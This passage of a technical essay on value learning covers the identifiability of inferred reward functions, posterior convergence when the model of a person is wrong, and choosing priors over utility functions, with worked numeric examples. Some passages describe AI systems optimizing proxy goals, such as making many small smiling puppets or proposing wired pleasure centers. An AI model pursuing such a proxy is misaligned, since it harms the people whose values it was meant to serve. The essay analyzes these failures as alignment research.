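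Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred both what people want and how far ahead they plan, using data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function and several planners that look different numbers of steps ahead. It then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation, since a person might plan further ahead on a quiet road than in front of an approaching car.

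On trips the method hadn't seen, the action it rated most probable matched the person's 64.7% of the time for road crossing and 71.8% for overtaking. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight scored 54.9% and 62.9%. The inferred reward function also differed from the greedy pair's, which rewards doing exactly what the person did. It favored moving forward in all ten types of road-crossing situation Kim and colleagues examined, although people more often stood still in six of them.

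These scores measure how well the method predicts people's actions, not how well it identifies what they want. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any rewards predicted them better still, at 68.9% and 79.4%. Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of what each person wanted. Their method and the standard one produced fairly similar reward functions, with average correlations of about 0.75 for road crossing and 0.86 for overtaking.

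Designers can give less weight to judgments that seem biased even if they have no theory of the bias, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes. This reduces the effect of a biased answer, but it doesn't reveal what the person would have said without the bias.

People also make mistakes because they are still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks toward zero. In general, designers can infer from its behavior only which action it prefers in each situation, not how it ranks the others. If they also assume the learner is roughly Boltzmann-rational, they can bound the error in the rewards they infer, and the bound depends on how often the learner visits each situation. But this assumption doesn't fit people well, since a perfectly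 Boltzmann-rational learner would need to know exactly how good every action is.

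## What the posterior converges to

An agent that keeps observing may become nearly certain of one utility function, but it can count on converging to the correct one only under three conditions. The correct function must be among the candidates with a prior above zero, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. The utility likelihood must match the process that produces the observations. And every other candidate must predict different frequencies than the correct function does for something the agent observes.

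To see how these conditions work, take two candidates, U1 and U2, and observations o_1, o_2 and so on that are independent given the correct utility function. Bayes' rule then gives

log [P(U1|h) / P(U2|h)] = log [P(U1) / P(U2)] + Σ_t log [P(o_t|U1) / P(o_t|U2)]

If U1 is correct and the likelihood is right, the average new term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two candidates' predictions. This is positive unless the predictions are identical, so the odds in favor of U1 grow exponentially. For example, an owner who prefers tea and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 picks tea 73% of the time. Each cup of tea adds 1 to the log-odds and each cup of coffee subtracts 1, for an average gain of 0.46 per choice. After 20 choices the log-odds average 9.2, or about 10,000 to 1.

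If the pool is infinite, every candidate may have zero probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, therefore define success as the posterior putting an arbitrarily large share of its probability arbitrarily close to the truth, given enough observations. Their results require the prior to put enough probability near the point of convergence.

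### Reward functions that predict the same data

Data often can't distinguish the correct function from every other candidate. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to the distribution of data the source would produce if R were correct. R1 and R2 are equivalent for that source if f(R1) = f(R2). Unlimited data can narrow the candidates to an equivalence class, a set of reward functions that are all equivalent to one another, but no further.

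Potential shaping is a standard way of turning one reward function into another in the same class:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the person takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be 0 where the episode ends. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward when the person enters s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when they leave it one step later, so the two amounts cancel after discounting.

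Suppose a woman walks to work either through the park or along the road, and γ = 0.9. The park has a potential of 10, and everywhere else has a potential of 0.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Park to work | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| **Whole park route, discounted** | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 |
| Home to road | 0 | 0 |
| Road to work | 10 | 10 |
| **Whole road route, discounted** | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

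Under R she mostly wants to get to work and slightly enjoys the park. Under R′ she loves the park and gets nothing from arriving at work if she came through the park. Both functions value the park route at 10 and the road at 9, so watching her commute can't show which is correct.

### What demonstrations and comparisons reveal

Skalse and colleagues derive the exact classes for several kinds of data. If a person is Boltzmann-rational, her complete behavior in one environment determines her reward function up to potential shaping and one other change, which redistributes reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, she might take a bus that is equally likely to use the coast road or the tunnel. A candidate that assigns 2 to the coast road and 0 to the tunnel predicts the same behavior as one that assigns the reverse, because the average reward for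 taking the bus is 1 under both.

A person who always acts optimally reveals less about her utilities than a Boltzmann-rational one. If β = 1, the Boltzmann-rational commuter takes the park route on 73% of mornings, which shows that it is worth 1 more to her than the road. A perfect maximizer takes the park route every day, whether it is worth slightly more or a thousand times more.

These limits don't depend on the amount of data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar theorem for rewards that depend only on the state and the action, and stresses that it holds however rich the data are.

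Comparisons can reveal more. Suppose the agent asks people which of two pieces of behavior is better, and they answer with Boltzmann noise. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can ask about pieces of any length, including doing nothing, the answers determine the reward of every possible step. For example, the agent could ask the commuter to compare walking into the park with doing nothing. With β = 1, she chooses the park 73% of the time under R and more than 99.99% of the time under R′. But if she compares only complete trips from home, potential shaping doesn't change her answers, so the ambiguity remains.

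Noise is again an advantage, because the frequency of mistakes can reveal the size of a preference. Noiseless answers show only which option is better, so they stay the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, and in some environments they stay the same under much more drastic changes to the rewards. But the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of a preference only if the noise has exactly the form the agent assumes and the agent sees each comparison many times.

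Real comparison data fall well short of this ideal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the comparisons used to train language models identify only differences in reward, and only over the range of behavior that people compared. What the answers reveal also depends on how people judge. A standard model assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip of behavior, while another assumes that they judge how far each clip falls short of the best decisions. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the second model has better identifiability properties.

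### When the ambiguity is harmless

An agent doesn't need to identify the exact reward function if the same action is optimal under every reward function consistent with the evidence. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the reward functions consistent with a Boltzmann-rational person's demonstrations all rank policies the same way, provided that the agent uses them in the environment where it learned them and with the same discount factor.

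This result still holds when a value learner averages several shaped versions of R, because their potentials average too and the average is another shaped version of R. The learner can therefore choose the commuter's route correctly while remaining completely unsure whether she loves the park.

Demonstrations from a perfect maximizer determine which policies are best but usually not how the others rank, which matters if the agent can't carry out the best one. Noiseless comparisons may not even determine the best policy when actions have random results. For example, knowing that someone prefers a good banana to an apple and an apple to a mealy banana doesn't show whether she should buy a banana that might be mealy.

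A new environment can make the ambiguity harmful. Suppose walking is worth 1.5 to the bus passenger, so she usually walks, and then the tunnel closes. The bus is now worth 2 if she likes the coast and 0 if she likes the tunnel. The two candidates fit her behavior before the closure equally well, but now taking the bus is better under the first and walking is better under the second.

Even a very small change can have this effect. Suppose one candidate assigns 100 to the coast and −98 to the tunnel, and another reverses these values. Under both, the bus is worth 1 on average when the two routes are equally likely. If the share of coast trips rises from 50% to 51%, the bus is worth 2.98 under the first candidate and −0.98 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an action has different effects in the old and new environments, its expected reward in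 the new one can be any number, depending on which reward function is chosen from the class.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. If the park's potential is 1,000 instead of 10, R′ gives 901 for entering the park and −990 for going on to work. At γ = 0.9 the park route is still worth 10. At γ = 0.91 it is worth only 0.1 and the road is worth 9.1, so the road is now better under R′, although the park is still better under R. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the discount factor, however small, each class contains reward functions that are as far apart as their measure allows, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

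These worst cases rely on candidates with enormous rewards that almost cancel. A pool without such candidates would limit the damage. But an agent that acts on people's behalf can rarely avoid a new environment, because its abilities differ from those of the people it watched.

Economists face the same problem when they use inferred preferences to predict how people will respond to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust describe researchers who inferred Danish drivers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then predicted what lower taxes would do. Economists can reduce the ambiguity in such models by assuming they already know the reward for one option in each situation. In the commuting example, assuming that the step from the park to work is worth 10 would rule out R′. But the commuting data can't be used to test that assumption, because R and R′ fit the data equally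 well.

### Observing people in several environments

If one environment can't separate two candidates, another might. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes differences between reward functions that no environment could reveal from those hidden only in a particular one. Differences in zero point and unit are of the first kind, and they never affect what a single person does. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can design environments freely can eliminate all other ambiguity in their setting, where each state has its own reward.

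Their method starts with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The experimenter builds an environment in which the person can stay in one state or move to another, and her choice shows which she prefers. A single environment can test many pairs, so each round eliminates half the remaining states. A similar tournament finds the worst state. Then, in every other state, the person chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds of the gamble to narrow down the state's reward, much as the prenatal-testing program narrowed down a patient's utilities. With 100 states, about 21 environments are enough to find every reward to within 1% of the full range.

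This result assumes a person who always acts optimally and an experimenter who can see what she would do in every state. Amin and Singh call the unlimited power to design environments unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can only add or remove walls in a maze. In one maze, a person always takes the shortest route to a place x. She may also like another place, y, that lies on some of the shortest routes. When the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the person goes to y, so y must be worth something to her.

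One experiment tested the idea on simulated mazes with 100 squares each. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the estimate came from a single maze, even the best of at least 1,000 combinations of maze and settings got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) later showed that two environments are typically enough to determine a noisy demonstrator's reward function up to a constant, provided that they differ suitably in their discount factors or in what actions lead to. If the agent knew that the commuter's discount factor had fallen to 0.5, it would expect her to take the park on 73% of mornings under R and 99% under R′. Changing the streets alone wouldn't separate R from R′, because they differ by potential shaping, which cancels out on every map. The two-environment result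 avoids this difficulty by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the agent could also watch one person whose surroundings change over time. Working alongside the person doesn't replace this variety, because the ambiguity remains if the two have only one task (*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

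The newest of these results, from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), concerns an agent with a fixed list of environments. The agent first collects demonstrations in each environment in turn, then in whichever one it expects to provide the most new information about the reward. The paper proves that the loss from relying on the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n in every environment on the list, where n is the number of rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward function.

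But some differences between reward functions don't affect behavior in any environment on the list, so no number of demonstrations can reveal them. In an environment outside the list, these differences can cause a permanent error. Villin and colleagues also assume they know how noisy the demonstrator is. If that assumption is wrong, their guarantees include an extra error that grows with how far the demonstrator falls short of the behavior they assumed.

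### The prior decides within a class

A value learner doesn't stop working when its data leave several candidates in the same class. It averages over them, using weights that never change relative to one another. The proof takes one line. For any history h,

P(U1|h) / P(U2|h) = [P(h|U1) / P(h|U2)] × [P(U1) / P(U2)]

If U1 and U2 are in the same class, they give every possible set of data the same probability. The first ratio on the right is therefore always 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The agent's own actions are also part of h, but their probabilities cancel because the agent chooses them from what it has seen so far, without knowing which candidate is correct.

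Suppose an assistant has watched the bus passenger for ten years and has only two candidate utility functions for her, one in which she likes the coast and one in which she likes the tunnel. When the tunnel closes, it has to decide whether to buy her a bus pass. If p is its probability that she likes the coast, the bus is worth 2p on average and walking is worth 1.5, so it buys the pass if p is above 0.75. The ten years of observation make no difference to this decision, which depends on the value of p its designers set at the start. The assistant buys the pass if they set p to 0.8 and doesn't if they set it to 0.7.

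The agent might still learn something from new kinds of data, such as what she says when the tunnel closes. But if no available data can distinguish two utility functions, their relative odds will never change from the prior odds.

### When the likelihood is wrong

So far the likelihood has been correct. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens when it isn't. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of candidates, which depends on the model, on which candidates the prior allows, and on how the data really arise. The members of this set are the candidates whose predictions are closest to the data in relative entropy, another name for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

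D(U) = Σ_o P_true(o) × log [P_true(o) / P(o|U)]

Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that the posterior also concentrates near the minimum of this quantity for a broad range of infinite pools. The quantity depends only on how well U predicts, not on whether U is the correct utility function.

A person's habits can therefore lead an agent to the wrong goal. Say a woman really prefers option A, but from habit she picks B 60% of the time. The agent has two candidates, "wants A" and "wants B", each of which assigns 1 to the preferred option and 0 to the other. Its likelihood is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Each time she picks B, the log-odds for "wants B" rise by 1, and each time she picks A they fall by 1. The expected change per choice is

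0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2

After 100 choices the expected log-odds are 20, which corresponds to odds of about 485 million (e^20) to 1 in favor of the wrong candidate. The actual odds depend on chance, but the wrong candidate has about a 97% probability of being ahead by then. Further choices make the agent more certain that the wrong candidate is correct.

Berk's result leads to the same conclusion. "Wants B" predicts that she will pick B 73% of the time, and "wants A" predicts 27%. The true rate is 60%, so "wants B" is closer. The relative entropy is 0.04 for "wants B" and 0.24 for "wants A", and the log-odds grow by the difference, 0.2, per choice.

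Berk also showed that several candidates can remain in the final set, and that the posterior may never settle among them. If she picked A and B equally often, both candidates would be equally close to the data, and the log-odds would move up and down at random. After 10,000 choices, the log-odds would typically be about 100 away from zero, so the agent would be practically certain of a candidate selected by chance.

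When several explanations fit equally well, a tiny error in the model can also change which one the agent's beliefs settle on. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which a person can blame her results on herself or on her circumstances. With a correct model, her beliefs settle on her circumstances, but an arbitrarily small error in the model makes them settle on the other explanation, even though both fit equally well in either case.

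### Which errors are tolerable

Many wrong likelihoods still lead to the right answer in the long run. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that someone fitting a curve can assume normally distributed measurement errors and still find the right curve when the errors have a different distribution. A person's habits are more likely to mislead the agent because they push choices in a consistent direction.

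Skalse and Abate determine exactly which errors the usual models of behavior can tolerate, given unlimited data. An agent that assumes Boltzmann-rational behavior with the wrong β still learns to rank all policies correctly, because the error only multiplies every reward by a positive number. A wrong β is the only error this model tolerates if the agent must rank every policy correctly.

The Boltzmann model can be much less accurate if the agent only needs to find the best policy. The person just has to take the best action more often than any other in every situation. The woman in the habit example does not meet this condition because she picks B 60% of the time. If she picked it only 40% of the time, the agent would converge on "wants A", even though its likelihood would still be wrong.

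Skalse and Abate prove that an agent has no margin for error if it assumes people always act optimally. They also prove that none of the standard models can guarantee a good result if the agent is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or what the person's actions lead to. In the worst case, the reward function it infers may be almost unrelated to the real one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they first prove a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the agent assumes but whose reward function is very different from the one the agent infers. This person's behavior differs from the agent's predictions precisely at the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

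They then add a smoothness condition, which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, so better models give better guarantees. If the person's discount factor differs from the one the agent assumes, the bound is proportional to the difference.

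Both conclusions about discounting can be true because they concern different pools of candidate reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including those with huge potentials like the 1,000 in the park. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the reward and that behavior changes smoothly with it. They also measure the error in the reward function itself, and acknowledge that a small error could cause a large loss in some new environments.

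Hong and colleagues tested their result on a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad, and the agent has to infer where the pad is. They collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the agent's model of the player from a near-perfect one to one that imitated these people, the agent's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the agent had to infer only one number, and a general-purpose assistant would have to infer far more.

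Other errors can reverse the agent's conclusion. In simulations for *Human irrationality*, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. A short-sighted person who walks to a small reward nearby may not have considered a larger one farther away. An agent that assumes she considered both will conclude that she values the near reward almost as much as the far one, or more.

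*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies agents that are wrong about which options a person had, like the one that didn't know the coffee machine was broken. In the most extreme cases, an agent mistakes the best available option for the worst and becomes confident of the opposite of the truth. Some of these errors do much less damage than others, so designers who are unsure which options a person had can try to err in the safer direction.

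### Why later observations may not help

When the goal is prediction, we usually want the posterior to converge on the closest candidate. If it rains on 60% of days, a forecaster who expects rain on 10% of them will soon lose posterior weight to a better one. Even if every forecaster in the pool is wrong, the posterior comes to favor the ones whose forecasts fit best. But when the goal is to learn what someone wants, the candidate that fits the data best needn't be close to right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the model of behavior is wrong, the reward function it implies is still well defined but needn't be the person's real one.

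A poor fit can at least reveal that something is wrong with the likelihood. In the habit example, "wants B" predicts 73 choices of B out of 100, and the woman makes about 60. That gap is about three standard deviations, so designers who checked the predictions would probably notice the problem.

If the designers try to fix this by letting the agent learn β as well, they will hide the problem. The agent will settle on "wants B" with β = 0.41, which predicts exactly 60%, and no further record of her choices in the same situation will contradict this. If it then starts bringing her B every day, it may never see her choose again, and it can't observe the utility she loses by not getting A.

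Modeling the habit makes the correct answer possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the designers add the hypothesis that she picks B automatically 45% of the time and otherwise chooses as someone who wants A would, with β = 1. This also predicts that she picks B about 60% of the time, so the agent now has two explanations that fit almost equally well. The posterior odds will stay close to the prior odds for a very long time, and if the predictions matched exactly, they would never change.

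The agent could distinguish the two explanations by watching her in an unfamiliar kitchen. Without the habit, she would pick A 73% of the time if she wants A and 40% of the time if she wants B. The agent would still have to assume that the habit doesn't affect her choices there and that her tastes are unchanged.

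## Choosing the prior over utility functions

An agent that can't tell a person's habits from her preferences has to rely on its prior. Designers therefore want a prior that includes the intended utility function, gives it enough weight for evidence to make it the most probable candidate soon enough, and sets sensible odds between candidates that no evidence will distinguish.

Leaving the intended utility function out of the prior is the worst mistake, because evidence can't undo it. Suppose a household robot's candidate functions differ only in how they trade off a clean floor against a quiet house, while its owner mainly wants her cat left in peace. She switches the vacuum off whenever the cat is in the room. No candidate includes the cat, so the robot can only conclude that she values quiet over cleanliness, and it eventually stops vacuuming altogether.

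Giving the intended function too little weight does much less harm. In the tea example, each choice adds 0.46 to the log-odds on average. If evidence about the cat accumulates at that rate, a candidate that starts with odds of a million to one against it reaches even odds after about 30 choices.

### Lists and formulas

The simplest prior assigns a probability to each utility function on a short list. Everitt and Hutter used one to test their reward-learning agent. They wrote ten utility functions by combining a constant, a straight line and a wave, put the simpler ones first, and gave the k-th function a weight proportional to 1/k. The first therefore had a probability of 34% and the last 3%. They could ensure that the list included the correct function because they had also built the toy world. They leave open which functions to include for real tasks.

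Everitt and Hutter also show how to derive the prior from the agent's reward predictions. If three candidates assign three different rewards to a state, the predicted probabilities of those rewards equal the candidates' probabilities. In their experiment, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the prior over all ten functions. The designers must know that the reward sensor works in those states, and they still need a reason to trust the predictions.

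A parametric family replaces the list with a formula that has adjustable numbers, such as a weighted sum of features. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the prior as a way for designers to encode what they know about the task, but assumes a uniform prior. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), a method for inferring the reward function behind a language model's behavior, gives each weight a Gaussian prior (a bell curve) centered on zero. The curves are equally wide, so no feature starts out more important than another.

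The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Suppose its standard deviation is 1 and one feature's true weight is 10. Under a Gaussian, the density at 10 is about 5 × 10^21 times lower than at zero. Under a Laplacian, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, it is only about 1.4 million times lower. A feature missing from the formula has a weight of exactly zero, so the robot that ignores the cat could have this kind of prior too.

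Designers can avoid choosing features by giving every state its own reward. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a common version in which these rewards are independent of one another. Evidence about one state's reward then gives the agent no information about another's. A robot could watch its owner mop up spills in the kitchen for a year without learning whether she minds them in the bathroom.

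### Spreading probability evenly

Designers who don't want to favor any candidate can use the maximum-entropy prior, the most spread-out distribution that fits what they know. If they know only which candidates are possible, this prior gives each the same probability. If they know only the mean and variance of a weight in the utility function, the prior over that weight is a Gaussian. *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) treats maximum entropy as one way of understanding simplicity, because it avoids unnecessary precision.

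A uniform prior depends on how the designers describe the possibilities. If the candidates are "wants tea" and "wants coffee", each gets a probability of one half. If the designers split the first into "wants Earl Grey" and "wants Assam", the probability that the owner wants tea rises to two thirds, although nobody has learned anything about her. Continuous weights have the same problem. A uniform prior for a weight between 0 and 1 puts half the probability below 0.5, while a uniform prior for its square puts only a quarter there.

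An even prior also doesn't make an agent cautious. If every unfamiliar outcome is as likely to be good as bad, a flooded kitchen and a bowl of fruit both have an expected utility of zero, so the agent would make no effort to prevent the flood.

### Weighting by simplicity

AIXI's prior over environments suggests a similar prior over utility functions:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U))

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Ray Solomonoff introduced weighting by program length in the 1960s for predicting sequences. The pool contains every computable utility function, so the designers can't accidentally leave out the intended one if it is computable. The prior also gives less weight to contrived candidates. "Prefers tea until 2031 and coffee afterwards" fits today's evidence as well as "prefers tea" does, but it needs a longer program. An agent needs some penalty of this kind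 to generalize from past choices to future ones.

But the intended function may need a long program too. The Arbital entry *Complexity of value* argues that a goal written without further reference to people would need a large amount of information to produce good results. It cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, which don't seem to reduce to one another. It also argues that value is fragile, because an agent with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might understand everything except that somebody has to be conscious to live it, and so achieve nothing of value. If neither definition can be compressed, a simplicity prior makes the incomplete one 2^400 times as probable as the complete one.

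Even a much smaller difference in length matters. Suppose a crude proxy is 100 bits (about a dozen typed characters) shorter than the intended function. The prior odds then favor the proxy by 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1. The natural logarithm of these odds is 100 × ln 2 ≈ 69.3.

If people follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the number of choices the agent has to see to close this gap depends on how much the candidates disagree.

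| How the two candidates differ | Average gain in log-odds per choice | Choices needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree about every choice, by a utility of 1 | 0.46 | About 150 |
| They disagree about every choice, by a utility of 0.1 | 0.005 | About 14,000 |
| They disagree by 1 about one choice in 100, and agree about the rest | 0.0046 | About 15,000 |
| They agree about every choice the agent sees | 0 | No number is enough |

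These are averages. In the first case, the proxy still has about an even chance of being ahead after 150 choices, and about a 3% chance after 200.

Soares's example belongs in the last row, since accurate ratings of real people can't distinguish a candidate that values happy people from one that values anything human-shaped that says it is happy. Soares suggests that the second may be the simplest generalization. If this proxy is 100 bits shorter than the intended function, the intended function's probability stays at about 10^−30. If the two functions' utilities are on a similar scale, the agent will act almost exactly as if the proxy were certain.

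Soares also explains why the two functions diverge so much once an agent optimizes the proxy. In ordinary experience, nearly everything that looks like a happy human is about two meters tall and has moral worth. The proxy counts things that look like happy humans but ignores their size and moral worth, so an agent can score highest by making many small ones that each take few resources. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training a system to recognize happy faces and voices and building an agent to produce what the system recognized. He later acknowledged that his proposal had this flaw.

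If raters mislabel one example in a thousand, each low rating for a smiling puppet provides about 10 bits of evidence against the proxy, so about ten independent ratings would cancel its lead. But another proxy may then take its place. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, programmers try to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, and each correction rules out one mistake without revealing the next. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more examples, it suggests a brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a person living in a simulation.

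The argument that human values are complex isn't conclusive. Arbital notes in its support that most long strings can't be compressed much, but this is true of strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution and culture. Arbital also allows that a short program might pick out human values by rerunning evolution until it produced something like humanity. Because K(U) ignores running time, the intended function could then be simple in principle. But such a program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

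Some evidence suggests that data can overcome a penalty for complexity. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which fits utility functions to people's social preferences, found that additional parameters were worth the added complexity. The result is encouraging where the pool contains the richer functions and people's choices distinguish them from the simpler ones, but it doesn't help with differences that never show up in the data.

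### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the 100-bit gap could grow, vanish or reverse in a different language. A language with a built-in instruction for detecting smiles would favor the puppet proxy, while one with a built-in test for consciousness might favor the intended function.

The choice of language matters little in the long run for predicting facts. A Solomonoff-style predictor makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of zeros and ones, and changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says that designers can reduce the effect of this choice by giving the predictor existing scientific knowledge before it starts.

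An agent that chooses its own actions may never recover from a bad prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can behave terribly if its designers choose the wrong programming language to define its prior. For any computable policy, the paper constructs a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects doing so to yield more than some small reward ε. While it does, it can't discover that the threat is false, because worlds with and without the threat look the same until it deviates.

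For example, the policy might predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly. An agent with the dogmatic prior would stick to it, though guessing at random would do better. The language behind this prior doesn't have to make ordinary programs much longer. If ε is 0.01, seven extra bits are enough.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior for an agent with a finite lifetime. It pairs every world in which pressing a button turns on a lamp with an equally weighted world in which not pressing it does, so all policies look equally good. A utility prior that gives each candidate and its opposite the same weight has a similar effect.

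Extra exploration can reduce the problem for beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts on it for a while. An agent that broke the dogmatic rule once could see that nothing terrible happened. But a value learner can't always test its goals this way. Building smiling puppets would teach it how to build puppets, but it would learn whether the puppets are any good only if somebody who knew told it.

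Designers could try to limit the bias by choosing a language that is easy to translate into some reference language, but Leike and Hutter point out that they would then have to choose the reference language. Another option is to measure complexity relative to what the agent already knows. Given a detailed model of a person, "what she wants" might need only a short program. But "what she says she wants" probably would too, so the intended function could avoid a large complexity penalty and still not be clearly favored by the prior.

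### Learning a prior from other people

Designers can collect data about what people want instead of guessing which utility functions are likely. Chajewska and Koller used interviews with 51 women at a prenatal diagnosis center in San Francisco, each of whom assessed 22 outcomes. The model that fitted best divided the women into three groups, each with its own typical utilities and way of combining the features of an outcome. In simulations, estimates that used a learned prior were more accurate than those based only on a person's own answers.

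The prior depends on how interviewers ask people about their utilities. Each woman in Chajewska and Koller's study assessed the outcomes both by choosing between gambles and by marking a scale. These two methods are known to give very different numbers, so Chajewska and Koller treated the answers as two separate databases and learned a different model from each.

A learned prior also pulls estimates for unusual people toward the average. Suppose other patients' utilities for an outcome average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new patient answers 0.2, with a typical error of 0.1. The agent will estimate 0.4. This correction is sensible if she was tired and misunderstood the question, but not if she meant what she said. Chajewska and Koller suggest asking patients with unusual answers more questions.

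Pooling people's answers causes another problem if the data don't record why the answers differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning then implicitly combines the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. Say 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The average scores are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. A prior centered on these scores would favor B for a new person, although there is a 60% chance that she prefers A.

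### Predicting values from other values

Population data are least useful for outcomes that nobody has experienced. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes inferring how someone would value such outcomes from other things they value. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because almost everyone values their health and scorpions threaten it. The same reasoning predicts that people would want to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened.

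In this account, the value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_x Impact(o, x)

Impact is the expected value of x's consequences if o happens minus their expected value if it doesn't, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 to her. An agent that mistakenly thought she valued vaccination for its own sake would keep offering her flu shots after the disease had died out.

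With a prior structured this way, an agent could assign probabilities to a few basic values and to a person's beliefs, then derive the utilities of many other outcomes from them. De Font-Reaulx therefore rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. This reduction to basic values seems right for scorpions and vaccines, whose value comes almost entirely from their effects. But the agent still needs a prior over the basic values. De Font-Reaulx also supports the proposal only with examples and a formula, not an experiment.

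Arbital gives a reason to doubt that the list of basic values is short. A weak agent that cares only about happiness may give people a little more freedom because this makes them happier, but a powerful one could produce far more happiness by other means and would have no further use for freedom. An agent that wrongly classed freedom as a means to happiness could therefore predict people's everyday preferences well and still go badly wrong once it became powerful. People's false beliefs are another difficulty. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to smoke only because they think it is harmless.

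Language models offer a more practical source of priors, since their training data contain much about what people want. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how people with different preferences would act, and combines these estimates with explicit priors using Bayes' rule. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) maintains a distribution over goals stated in ordinary language and updates it during a conversation, so designers don't have to fit every goal into a formula in advance. But the agent still has to work out how well each outcome satisfies a goal such as "keep the cat happy", and a language model may do this badly.

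In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward function for each robot task, and the robot learned a correction to it from preferences. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, starting from the written reward worked better than the two other starting points tested. But in one movement task from another benchmark, the language model correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and torso height, then combined them in a way that rewarded not moving. The robot had to unlearn part of this before the correction could help.

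### Justifying a prior over goals

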